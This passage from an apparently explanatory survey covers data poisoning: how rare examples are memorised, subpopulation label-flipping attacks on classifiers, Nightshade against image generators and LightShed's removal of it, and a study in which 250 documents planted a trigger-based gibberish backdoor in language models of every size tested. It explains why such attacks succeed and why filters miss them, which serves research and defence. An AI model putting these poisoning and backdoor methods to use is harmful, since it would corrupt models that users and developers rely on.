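Part of the result comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs looked alike but mostly came from different series, so duplicates don't explain the whole effect. The duplicates are still relevant to poisoning, because they show that a training example has the most influence when it closely resembles a future input. An attacker who knows what that input will look like can deliberately make a training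 example that resembles it.

In another experiment, they took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features had already encoded the labels, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made little difference. Deleting a false example from a poisoned network's training data and retraining only the last layer would therefore probably leave much of the example's effect in place.

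Earlier experiments by Arpit and colleagues seemed to contradict the theory. Some techniques for restraining a network reduced its ability to fit random labels without much loss of accuracy on true ones, and they concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of the restrained networks were still memorising a lot by his definition, because they fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while their test accuracy was at most 78%.

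### False associations from a handful of images

A rare example can mislead a network even when its label is correct. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) mentions a face classifier whose training set had an image of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then rated any picture with a pink background as more likely to show Tony Blair.

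They studied the effect on MNIST, Fashion (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, which have 50,000 to 60,000 training images each. They chose a target class, picked a few of its images at random and added a fixed pattern to them, such as a small square in a corner or faint random noise across the whole picture. They left the labels unchanged. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of the target class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

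With the strongest noise pattern, this count rose markedly after one to three altered training images, on all three datasets and for both target classes. Small squares had a weaker effect than patterns spread over the whole image. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed across the trained models, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10.

One to three images were enough to create an association but not necessarily to change predictions, because a 10-point rise in a probability often leaves the predicted class unchanged. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on test images with the pattern added. Some of the stronger patterns reduced this accuracy even for networks trained without them, by obscuring the picture. Training on altered images reduced it further, starting at around 10 to 100 images.

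A few images are enough because no other training image contained the pattern, as with a backdoor trigger. In a simplified linear model, Yang and colleagues found that the effect jumped sharply as soon as the share of altered examples rose above zero, if the pattern stood out clearly from natural variation in the same part of the input.

They also tested a more natural version of the problem, using photographs of sixty kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn or water. They removed one setting from the training data and put back a few pictures of one kind of object in that setting, such as aeroplanes in autumn. Then they checked whether the network mistook other objects in autumn for aeroplanes. Ten pictures among tens of thousands had a statistically significant effect in five of nine trials, so a rare coincidence in the training data can mislead a network but does not always do so.

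Stronger penalties on large weights and random noise added to the inputs both weakened the artificial associations, but neither removed them completely. When properly tuned, both methods caused little loss of accuracy. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples were ineffective.

### When a lone label deserves belief

Feldman's argument applies to false labels as well as true ones. A learner that fits every lone correctly labelled example will also fit a lone mislabelled one, and coupling then spreads the error to the rest of the group. Whether fitting the mislabelled example is still the best policy depends on how reliable labels are in general.

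Feldman extends the theorem to data with labelling errors. Leaving a lone example unfitted then adds τ₁ times a margin to the expected error, where the margin is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If the given label is not the most likely one, the margin counts as zero and the theorem gives no reason to fit the example.

Suppose the earlier Zipf example has two equally likely classes, 1% of the 50,000 labels are wrong, and all 500 errors fall on the 8,500 lone examples. A lone label is then wrong 5.9% of the time, and the margin is still 0.88. If an attacker adds five more false examples of new kinds, the error rate among lone examples remains 5.9%. Fitting every lone example is still the best general rule, so the classifier learns the attacker's five along with the rest. An item seen once makes up about one in 106,000 inputs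 on average, so the attacker's examples barely affect overall accuracy.

In a rare group, one wrong label can outweigh strong evidence from the rest of the training set. Suppose the other examples imply a 95% chance that a file is malicious, but the file is labelled "harmless". If 1% of labels are wrong, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance that the file is harmless, so the learner should believe the label. If 10% are wrong, the chance is only 32%, and the learner should reject the label. The more reliable labels usually are, the more evidence a learner needs to overrule one.

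Poisoning violates the theorem's assumptions that examples are random draws and that the error rate applies to the data in general. An attacker concentrates errors where they help the attack, so the labels for one small malware family may all be false while 99% of the whole collection is correct. The theorem therefore shows that a learner tuned for the best accuracy on honest data will fit the poisoned samples, but not that fitting them helps the victim. The learner fits them because it cannot detect that the usual error rate does not hold for this family.

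How readily a network memorises depends on choices such as how long it is trained and how strong any penalties are, and training doesn't automatically adjust these to the share of wrong labels. Feldman notes that the labels in standard benchmarks are mostly correct and that the usual training methods are in effect tuned to memorise quite aggressively. A developer who uses the same settings on files or messages labelled by strangers is relying on those labels to be as accurate, which they may not be.

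### Limiting the influence of each example

Memorisation is also a privacy problem. If a network's output on a medical record depends on whether the record was in the training set, an outsider may be able to tell that it was there. Yang and colleagues found that their altered images were generally easier to detect in this way when there were only a few of them. Differential privacy, invented to prevent such leaks, limits how much any one example can change the outcome of a computation.

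The formal definition compares two training sets, Z and Z′, that differ in one entry. A randomised training procedure M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(Z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(Z′) ∈ S] + δ

S might be the set of trained models that classify a certain file as harmless. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so if 10% of training runs without the example produce such a model, at most about 11% (plus δ, which is normally tiny) of runs with it will. With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so a probability of 0.01% could in principle rise to about 30%.

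Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. Feldman shows that if ten labels are equally likely, a differentially private learner reproduces the label of a lone example with a probability of at most e^ε/10 + δ, averaged over the possible labels. For ε = 1 this is about 27%. For ε = 8 the bound is far above 100%, so it sets no limit, although networks trained with that value may still memorise less in practice.

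The limit weakens when several examples change together, because ε is multiplied by their number. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.11 for one example, 2.7 for ten and about 22,000 for a hundred. A private learner can therefore learn common groups well. The same rule guarantees protection against a small number of poisoned samples, but this protection weakens as the attacker adds more.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy in neural networks with DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, DP-SGD computes the gradient for every example in the batch and shortens, or "clips", any gradient longer than a fixed length C. It then averages the results and adds random noise to the step.

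Both changes affect rare examples most. Clipping shortens the large gradients that come from labels contradicting the network's prediction, and lone examples depend on those gradients for their effect. The noise matters little for a common group, because a thousand similar examples push the weights in the same direction and their combined effect is much larger than the noise. A lone example's effect may be too small to distinguish from the noise. Yang and colleagues tested clipping alone on the false associations they studied and found that it did not weaken them without lowering accuracy. They describe full differential privacy as a provable remedy that can greatly reduce accuracy.

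### What rare groups lose

Experiments showed that private training reduces accuracy, and the theory later explained which groups are most affected. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that the loss falls mainly on under-represented classes and groups. In the paper's example, a classifier that predicted gender from photographs was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

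Feldman's model reproduces this pattern. It has ten classes, 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies, and a learner whose memorisation scores cannot exceed 0.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.8. With 50,000 training examples, this limit adds 1.5 points to the error. With 10,000 examples it adds 3.5 points, because more subpopulations then depend on a single example. If one group of people supplies 50,000 records to a shared training set and another supplies 10,000, the same privacy rule adds more than twice as much error for the smaller group.

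The accuracy a group loses under private training depends on more than the group's size. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a case in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 points for well-represented classes and 68 for an under-represented class. But on two datasets about people, the minority did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the type of model and the complexity of each group's data also matter. Later work summarised in *SoK* (2023), an overview of privacy and fairness research, found unequal losses when models classified X-ray images and predicted patient deaths. The disparity appeared even with slight imbalances and loose privacy guarantees. It was smaller with PATE, a method in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each label.

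In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to explain how the loss arises during training by analysing a two-layer network. Each input in their model contains a signal shared by its whole class and a second pattern that varies between examples but is still typical of the class. The shared signal is enough to classify some inputs, but long-tailed ones depend more on the second pattern, which the network has to memorise. The researchers prove that this memorisation builds up step by step in training, that clipping shrinks each contribution, and that the added noise disrupts what has built up. Their upper bound on the error rises faster with noise for long-tailed inputs than for the data as a whole. Comparing upper bounds is weaker than comparing the errors themselves, but experiments can check whether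 the pattern holds.

They tracked how closely the network's weights matched each part of the input on artificial data. Without privacy, the network learned the shared signal and the memorised patterns to a similar extent. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the match with the memorised patterns was much weaker. They also trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested them separately on typical and unusual images. Accuracy was nearly the same on both without privacy, but clearly lower on the unusual images with privacy. Any network that learns less well might struggle with unusual images, so this gap alone doesn't show that lost memorisation is the cause. The artificial data provide better evidence for that, though only for a small network and inputs built to fit the theory.

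DP-SGD treats a lone false example and a lone true one in the same way, which is a problem for a security product. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for confusing valid rare examples with errors, so that privacy mechanisms which suppress the errors discard the valid examples too. They describe tests that might separate the two. For instance, separately trained models tend to make consistent predictions for valid rare examples but not for outliers. Such tests may catch accidental errors, such as a blurred photograph with a careless label. They are less likely to catch a poisoned sample that is an ordinary member of a small malware family except for its false label.

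## Poisoning one small group in image classifiers and image generators

An ordinary example with a false label is the simplest poisoned sample to make, and in a rare group it can be very hard to recognise. Jagielski and colleagues measured how many such samples it takes to make a classifier fail on one small group of inputs. One mislabelled example for each genuine member of the group was often enough to do serious damage. For some groups of photographs, this was only a few dozen samples.

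### How the attacker picks a group

The attacker in these experiments can only add examples to the training set. They never see the genuine training examples or the finished model's weights, and they cannot alter the images the model later classifies. They know the victim's loss function and type of network, and they have a second collection of images from the same source and enough computing power to train a similar model.

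An attacker can choose a group using a dataset's annotations. The face photographs in UTKFace, for example, are labeled with each person's age and race as well as gender, so an attacker who wants to damage a gender classifier can pick people over 60 of one race.

The other way needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on their own images and records the numbers its last hidden layer produces for each. Images that the network treats alike get similar numbers, and a standard clustering procedure sorts them into 100 groups. In a test on a small CIFAR-10 network, attacks on groups found this way raised the error on the five worst-hit groups by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 19 points when the clustering used raw pixels. The attack depends on coupling, so it works best on images that the network represents similarly, whether or not their pixels match.

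In the basic version of the attack, the poisoned samples are unaltered photographs of the chosen group, all with the same wrong label.

### What 126 false labels did

The strongest result came from VGG-16, a network with 134 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. Jagielski and colleagues trained it further on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they added one poisoned sample for each genuine one in the targeted group, the error on the worst-hit group rose by 74 points. The paper's introduction gives the number of poisoned samples as 126, while its results give the average group size as 144. Either figure is between 0.5% and 0.6% of the training set. In a gender classifier trained on 7,000 faces, 29 poisoned samples raised the error on one group by 50 points.

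These are the worst of 100 groups, so they overstate what an attacker should expect from a typical one. The test groups are also small. A group with 29 members among 7,000 training images should have about 25 among the 6,054 test images, and with so few, chance alone can shift a measured error of 50% by about 10 points (one standard error). The averages for the five worst-hit groups are steadier:

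| False examples per genuine one | Expected error of a nearest-neighbour rule | Rise in error, CIFAR-10 | Rise in error, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 29 points | 24 points |
| 1 | 50% | 62 points | 39 points |
| 2 | 67% | 63 points | 43 points |

As false labels are added, the measured error rises roughly as it would for a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example and so misclassifies a test image when that example is falsely labelled. This rise is more gradual than it would be if the network treated all members of a group as identical, in which case the error would jump from zero to 100% as soon as false labels outnumbered genuine ones.

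Accuracy on images outside the group fell by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on faces, averaged over the same five attacks with one false example per genuine one. The face classifier was 96.3% accurate before the attack, so a fall of 2.9 points nearly doubled its errors. A developer who knew the earlier accuracy would notice the drop with 6,000 test images, but not which group was most affected. The attack on faces was therefore easier to detect than the counting argument implies.

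The results also depend on what the attacker knows. When Jagielski and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 groups with a different type of network from the victim's, the average rise on the five worst-hit groups was 16 points instead of 62.

Attacks on annotated groups did less damage on average but affected recognisable groups of people. In one face experiment, accuracy on people over 60 annotated "Latino or Middle Eastern" fell from 100% to 60%. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15 points. The classifier received only pixels and predicted only gender, but it had learned enough about age and race for the damage to vary with them.

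### Why a local learner cannot defend itself

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that one kind of learner cannot resist this attack. They assume the data consist of k separate groups and have two possible labels. The learner is "locally dependent", meaning that it labels each group using only the training labels in that group, and it picks the majority label.

The attacker finds the smallest group and adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. If the group had 20 genuine examples labelled A, it now has 20 labelled A and 20 labelled B. The training set would look the same if the B labels were genuine and the A labels false, so the learner can only guess which label is correct. One more false example gives the wrong label a majority.

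With n training examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k members, so the attacker never needs more than n/k false examples to force a tie, and often needs far fewer. For 1,000 examples in five groups, n/k is 200. But if the smallest group supplies 1% of the data on average, there is a more than 99% chance that it has at most 20 members, and in that case 20 false examples are enough.

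*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to groups of any size and to attackers who change existing labels. Such an attacker has to flip just over half of a group's labels, because each flip removes a genuine label and adds a false one.

It is less clear how far the proof applies to neural networks. Local dependence is an extreme form of coupling, and Feldman proved coupling for nearest-neighbour rules but only thought it likely for deep networks. Certain wide, shallow networks also behave like local learners if training stops early and not too many labels are wrong. Gupta and colleagues measure local dependence with a value δ. When δ = 0, the learner's predictions for any example follow the same probabilities as its predictions for the whole group. Their proof covers only this case, though they expect learners with a small δ to be vulnerable too. In Jagielski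 and colleagues' own experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero even with two false examples per genuine one, which suggests that deep networks are only partly local.

A less local learner can use evidence from other groups. If every other breed of dog has the label "dog", a cluster of terriers labelled "cat" looks suspicious. But a learner that overrides the labels of small groups also misclassifies genuine exceptions, which is the trade-off from the previous section.

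The proof also assumes no human help. A person who inspects a few of the terriers can break the tie immediately, and so can a trusted validation set that includes terriers. But somebody has to think of checking terriers beforehand.

### Filters that removed the genuine images

Many defences try to find training examples that look out of place. TRIM trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss and repeats. SEVER is similar but looks for unusual gradients. Jagielski and colleagues tested both on the face classifier and gave both the exact number of poisoned samples to look for, which no real defender would know.

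With two false examples per genuine one, TRIM reduced the rise in error from 48 points to −2 in one of the two worst-hit groups and from 31 to 6 in the other. In a third group, however, the rise went from 24 points to 26. SEVER was more even but weaker, leaving a rise of 17 or 18 points in each of the four reported groups.

A small artificial example shows how TRIM can make things worse. The dataset had three groups of 20 points, and the attacker added 30 falsely labeled points to one group. The model learned the false label for that group because it was now the majority label, so the group's genuine points had the highest loss and TRIM removed them.

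Two other defences, activation clustering and spectral signatures, were designed to find backdoors by looking for unusual patterns in a network's internal features. Activation clustering caught all of the roughly 40 poisoned faces, but it flagged about 1,800 images, around a quarter of the training set. Removing all the flagged images reduced the damage to the target group only from 22 points to 19 and lowered accuracy elsewhere by 3.8 points. On a collection of film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training set but caught only 13% of the poisoned samples, slightly fewer than random deletion would have caught.

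These filters struggle because the poisoned samples are ordinary images or reviews from the same source as the rest. Backdoor defences look for a feature that poisoned samples share and genuine ones lack, but here only the label is wrong. A wrong label stands out only when compared with the rest of its group, where the attacker has supplied at least as many examples as the defender.

### Why some groups are harder to poison

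Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied why some groups resist poisoning. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. They ran it on 1,430 artificial datasets with two features each, which varied in how far apart the classes were and how many labels were random. For each of 12,317 groups, they searched for the smallest number of poisoned samples that made the classifier mislabel at least half of the group.

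Nearly every group was easy to attack when the classes overlapped. In one such dataset, with 2,000 genuine examples, the hardest to attack of four illustrated groups required 70 poisoned samples, or 3.5%. With well-separated classes, the groups differed much more, and the four illustrated needed between about 5% and 36%.

A quantity that Rose and colleagues call the model loss difference predicted how many samples the attack would take, while the group's size and the classifier's accuracy on it did not. The model loss difference is the lowest loss on the clean training data among classifiers that get at least half the group wrong, minus the loss of the normal classifier. If the difference is small, a classifier can misclassify the group with little effect on its other predictions. If the difference is large, it can't misclassify the group without also misclassifying many of its neighbours,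 and the genuine examples of those neighbours make the attack harder.

Unlike a local learner, a linear classifier has to shift its whole boundary to get one group wrong, so the number of genuine examples in the boundary's path matters more than the number in the group. This may explain why group size made no difference, even though the counting argument depends on the number of genuine examples. A deep network can bend its boundary around a small group, so the group's own size should matter more there.

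Rose and colleagues repeated the test on Adult, a set of US census records from which a classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Among women in clerical jobs, the attack on those recorded as "unmarried" needed poisoned samples equal to 2% of the 15,682 training records, or about 310. The attack on those recorded as "not in family" needed 7%, or about 1,100. The two groups were similar in size, and the normal classifier made no errors on either.

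The variation in this dataset depends partly on the share of people with the same description who earn more than $50,000. The larger that share, the easier it is to push the rest of the group over the boundary. But groups with nearly the same share still differed widely, so a developer could not identify the vulnerable groups from their descriptions. A better attack might also need fewer samples, so the measured numbers don't guarantee that any group is safe.

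### Larger models, and small groups that resisted

If larger networks are better at memorising, they might also be easier to poison. Jagielski and colleagues saw signs of this on CIFAR-10, where the same kind of attack raised the error on the worst-hit group by 35 points in a small network and 74 in VGG-16.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea directly in 1,626 poisoning experiments, in which they flipped the labels of existing examples. They used networks of several sizes on the Adult records, on CivilComments (internet comments labelled toxic or not) and on CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which the networks sorted by gender). Overall, poisoning clearly did more damage to larger networks, though the trend was weak for photographs. When half of a group's labels were false, the damage was 82% greater in the largest networks than in the smallest on Adult and 27% greater on CivilComments,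 but no greater on CelebA. When two thirds were false, the differences were 89%, 45% and 22%.

The results varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. One group in CivilComments consisted of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. Flipping two thirds of its labels, about 0.08% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the group by 2 percentage points in BERT Tiny, the smallest language network in the study, and by 82 points in the larger BERT Medium. For large groups, network size hardly mattered, because there were enough false labels to change even the small networks.

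The smallest groups were the hardest to poison, which seems to contradict the idea that rare groups are easy targets. Even strong attacks lowered accuracy on them by an average of only 4 points in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks did not generalise the false labels across these groups. They had defined the groups by annotations such as "blond hair, old, pale skin, no beard, slim", and a network may not treat everyone who fits that description as similar. It may instead compare each photograph with many outside the group, whose labels are correct. The damage also depends on accuracy before the attack, since accuracy that is already low cannot fall much further.

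Rarity therefore helps an attacker only if the network separates the group from the rest of the data. Jagielski and colleagues' clusters were separate in this way because they came from a network's own features, and attacks on them usually did more damage than attacks on annotated groups. A malware family whose files share a lot of unusual code would probably be separate too.

None of these networks had more than about 134 million weights, which is small by current standards. The results don't show whether much larger models would be even more vulnerable. In language models, researchers have studied that question mainly with backdoors.

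### Image generators and sparse concepts

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Most such models use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The models learn from images paired with captions, which serve the same purpose as a classifier's labels. Because developers collect hundreds of millions of these pairs from the web, many people assumed that an attacker would need millions of poisoned samples.

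*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argues that to spoil a model's pictures of dogs, an attacker has to outweigh only the training images related to dogs, not the whole training set. The researchers counted how often nouns, which they treated as concepts, appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. When the count included images captioned with related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", more than 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the images. The paper calls this concept sparsity.

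The paper's abstract mentions thousands of training samples per concept, but a concept that appears in 0.04% of 600 million images has 240,000. "Dragon" appears with about 294,000 images and "alien" with about 52,000. If the effect of poisoning depended only on the number of samples, a few hundred could not outweigh so many.

Shan and colleagues first tried plainly mislabelled pairs, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They attacked 121 objects and art styles, one at a time, in two situations:

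| Training | Clean data used | Clean images related to an average concept | Mislabelled samples and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model from scratch | 1 million pairs | 2,260 | 500: 77%; 1,000: 92% |
| An update to a finished model | 100,000 new pairs | 986,000 before the update | 750: 85%; 1,000: over 90% |

The success rate is the share of generated pictures that an image classifier assigned to the wrong concept. For clean models, this share was below 8%.

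In the second row, the model had already learned from the 986,000 images before the update, so the 750 poisoned samples didn't compete with them during that update. If the new pairs contained each concept about as often as the old ones did, an average concept had only about 160 related clean images in the update, and the poisoned samples outnumbered them by more than four to one. The poisoned samples still had to overcome what the model already knew. The situation is realistic because companies do update models this way to avoid the expense of training from scratch. Poisoning an update is also much easier for the attacker than getting poisoned samples into the original training run.

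### Why a hundred samples were enough

Nightshade is an improved version of this attack. Shan and colleagues reached a success rate of 70% to 80% with about 50 Nightshade samples, and with 200 they exceeded 84% on all four models they tested. In one example, 50 samples made Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator, produce cows when asked for cars. The paper's headline figure is fewer than 100 samples.

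The improvement comes from how each sample affects training. Genuine pictures of dogs show different breeds, poses and backgrounds, and their captions mention many other things. Each picture therefore pushes the model's weights in a somewhat different direction, and much of their effect cancels out. Nightshade's captions concentrate on one concept, and its samples all train the model towards the same typical image of another concept, so their effects add up.

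Suppose every training example moves the weights by one unit. If only a fifth of each genuine example's movement is in the direction that matters for "dog", 100 genuine examples move the weights 20 units in that direction. Twenty poisoned samples that all move the weights in exactly the opposite direction cancel this out. In the earlier formula, k and m should then stand for total influence rather than the number of examples.

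The same principle applies to classifiers. In one of Rose and colleagues' examples, an attack aimed at a well-chosen false boundary needed 87 poisoned samples, while one aimed at a worse boundary needed 647 to do the same damage to the same group. When Jagielski and colleagues altered their poisoned images to increase the images' influence on a small face classifier, the average rise in error went from 8 points to 39. Altering the images took more than five hours of computation per attack, and a version of the method that used less computation gave no improvement on the larger network.

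Using the smaller model that they trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues also measured how the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the amount of clean data. It rose in proportion, as the counting argument predicts, and on average an attack needed poisoned samples equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. If the same proportion held for a model trained from scratch on 600 million images, poisoning an average concept, with 986,000 related images, would take about 20,000 samples, so the figure of "fewer than 100" should not be applied to that case.

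Damage to one concept spreads to similar ones, which is another form of coupling. When an attack used 100 poisoned samples against one concept, the success rate was 85% for that concept, 76% for its closest neighbours in meaning and about 5% for distant concepts. If "dog" has been poisoned, replacing it with "puppy" in a prompt therefore does little to avoid the damage.

Attacks on many concepts at once also degraded images of things that nobody had targeted. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts with 100 samples each, the quality of all generated images fell to about the level of a model from 2017. But disabling the whole model still took a large share of the data. The attacks added 25,000 poisoned samples to an update with 100,000 clean pairs, a poisoning rate of 20%, which is the same rate the paper cites for attacks intended to ruin a classifier altogether.

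### Detecting and removing the altered images

Plainly mislabelled pairs are easy to catch because the picture doesn't match the caption. Developers already use separate models to score how well the two match, and one such filter found 89% of the mislabelled samples while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. It works because the separate model learned from other data, so it provides an independent check on the caption. The filters in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments had no such check.

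Nightshade gets around this by pairing a real picture of a dog with a caption about a dog. The tool changes the picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough that the generator's internal features for it resemble those of a cat. The same filter then caught only 47% of the samples. A filter that removed high-loss pairs also caught 47%, but the attacker had supplied 300 samples, and the remaining 159 were more than enough. Writing new captions automatically didn't help either, since the captioning program usually also identified a dog.

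Shan and colleagues intended these samples as a defence. They released Nightshade as a free program that artists could use to alter their pictures before posting them online, to deter companies from ignoring requests not to train on the pictures. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The researchers argued that even if developers learned to detect the altered pictures, Nightshade would still work as a "do-not-train" mark, because developers would leave those pictures out.

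Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, presented a method that undermines this argument. Anyone can download the protection tools and use them to make pairs of clean and altered pictures. LightShed trains a network on such pairs to reconstruct the alteration in a picture. If the reconstruction contains a clear enough pattern, LightShed marks the picture as altered and subtracts the pattern. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, reports that LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the alterations. A developer could then train on the pictures. The team concludes in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that such tools give artists "only a false sense of protection".

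A developer would accept a few mistakes per ten thousand pictures. If LightShed wrongly flagged 0.02% of clean pictures, it would flag 120,000 in a collection of 600 million, and discarding them all would hardly affect the model. The cost of running the detector on every picture is probably a bigger obstacle.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the regularity of the alterations, which are simpler and more alike than the pictures they are applied to. The paper therefore explores less regular alterations, which might be harder to reconstruct. But these would also have to survive methods that don't need to recognise a particular pattern. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes removing protections with ordinary image-editing models,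 without the matched pairs LightShed requires.

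## How 250 documents changed language models of every size tested

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is also a classifier. It reads text and predicts which token (a word or part of a word) comes next, so its categories are the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The next token in each training document serves as the label, so nobody has to label the examples. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns from billions of tokens, many of them from public web pages, so anyone who publishes a web page may be supplying training labels.

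Earlier experiments on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. A 0.1% share of that text would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Much smaller models also needed about 250 documents.

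### Gibberish after a trigger

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio recommended by earlier research, which came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, so the smallest training set had about 6 billion tokens. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

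Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (a short fixed phrase), then a long run of random tokens. A model that learns from such documents should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training.

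Their measure was perplexity, which is calculated from the same loss that training minimises:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text had visibly degraded.

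The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The AI company Anthropic, which did the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of the training runs. With 250 documents and the normal amount of text, they show roughly the following:

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents read when the effect began | Rise in perplexity late in training |
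|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of poisoned documents processed before the effect began varied by less than a factor of two, and was highest for the smallest model. In runs with 500 poisoned documents, the effect began after about 100 to 125 of them at every model size, which suggests that the runs with only 100 ended just too early. "Near-constant" describes these results fairly, although three runs per combination are too few to tell whether the remaining differences between sizes are real.

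### Separating the number from the poisoning rate

In this comparison, the larger models also trained on more clean text. If larger models learn more from each example, that could have hidden the clean text diluting the poison. The runs with half and twice the usual text help to rule this out, because they vary the amount of clean text but keep the model the same. The 600-million-weight model began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

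Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They used a model with 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, an openly available family. They started from a publicly released copy saved halfway through training and continued training it with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. After the same number of poisoned samples, the attack worked about equally well at every rate, even though the models with lower rates had been trained on much more clean text.

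They also took copies that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text and gave each one batches containing only poisoned samples. After four of these batches, all three had learned the language switch well, so four times as much earlier clean training had no visible effect.

The arrangement of the samples did matter, as the model needed more poisoned samples in total when a batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. All samples in a batch contribute to a single step, so 100 poisoned samples in one batch can move the model towards the planted behaviour only once. Spread over 100 batches, they can do so 100 times, with each step building on the last. The four wholly poisoned batches contained about 4,100 samples, far more than 250, which fits this hypothesis, but the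 two experiments differed in too many ways for a close comparison. An attacker with a few hundred documents would rarely have many in one batch anyway.

Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. In one test, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took many more steps than the one before. The speed of the decline also depended on the arrangement of the poisoned samples, but the researchers had too few cases to find a rule. Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too, but clean training soon stopped this. A tester who tried similar phrases would then be less likely to discover the backdoor.

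The number of poisoned samples also mattered far more than their share of the training data during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of selected examples.

### Why clean text does not outvote the trigger

The counting formula k/(k + m) suggests why the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share of the training set. No genuine document contains the trigger, so k is zero whether the rest of the training set has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. In the Nightshade experiments, the training data did include genuine pictures of the targeted concept, and the number of poisoned samples needed rose in proportion to the number of those pictures.

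More than 100 poisoned documents were needed, although the formula, taken literally, implies that one should be enough. This is probably because training on clean text still weakens the backdoor indirectly. The number of steps a network needs to learn to treat the trigger as an exception may depend more on the network and the size of each step than on the amount of clean text. This is an interpretation, since the results don't establish the cause.

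Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make part of the argument precise for classifiers with two categories. The idea is easiest to see in a classifier with two features, x₁ and x₂, which predicts the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

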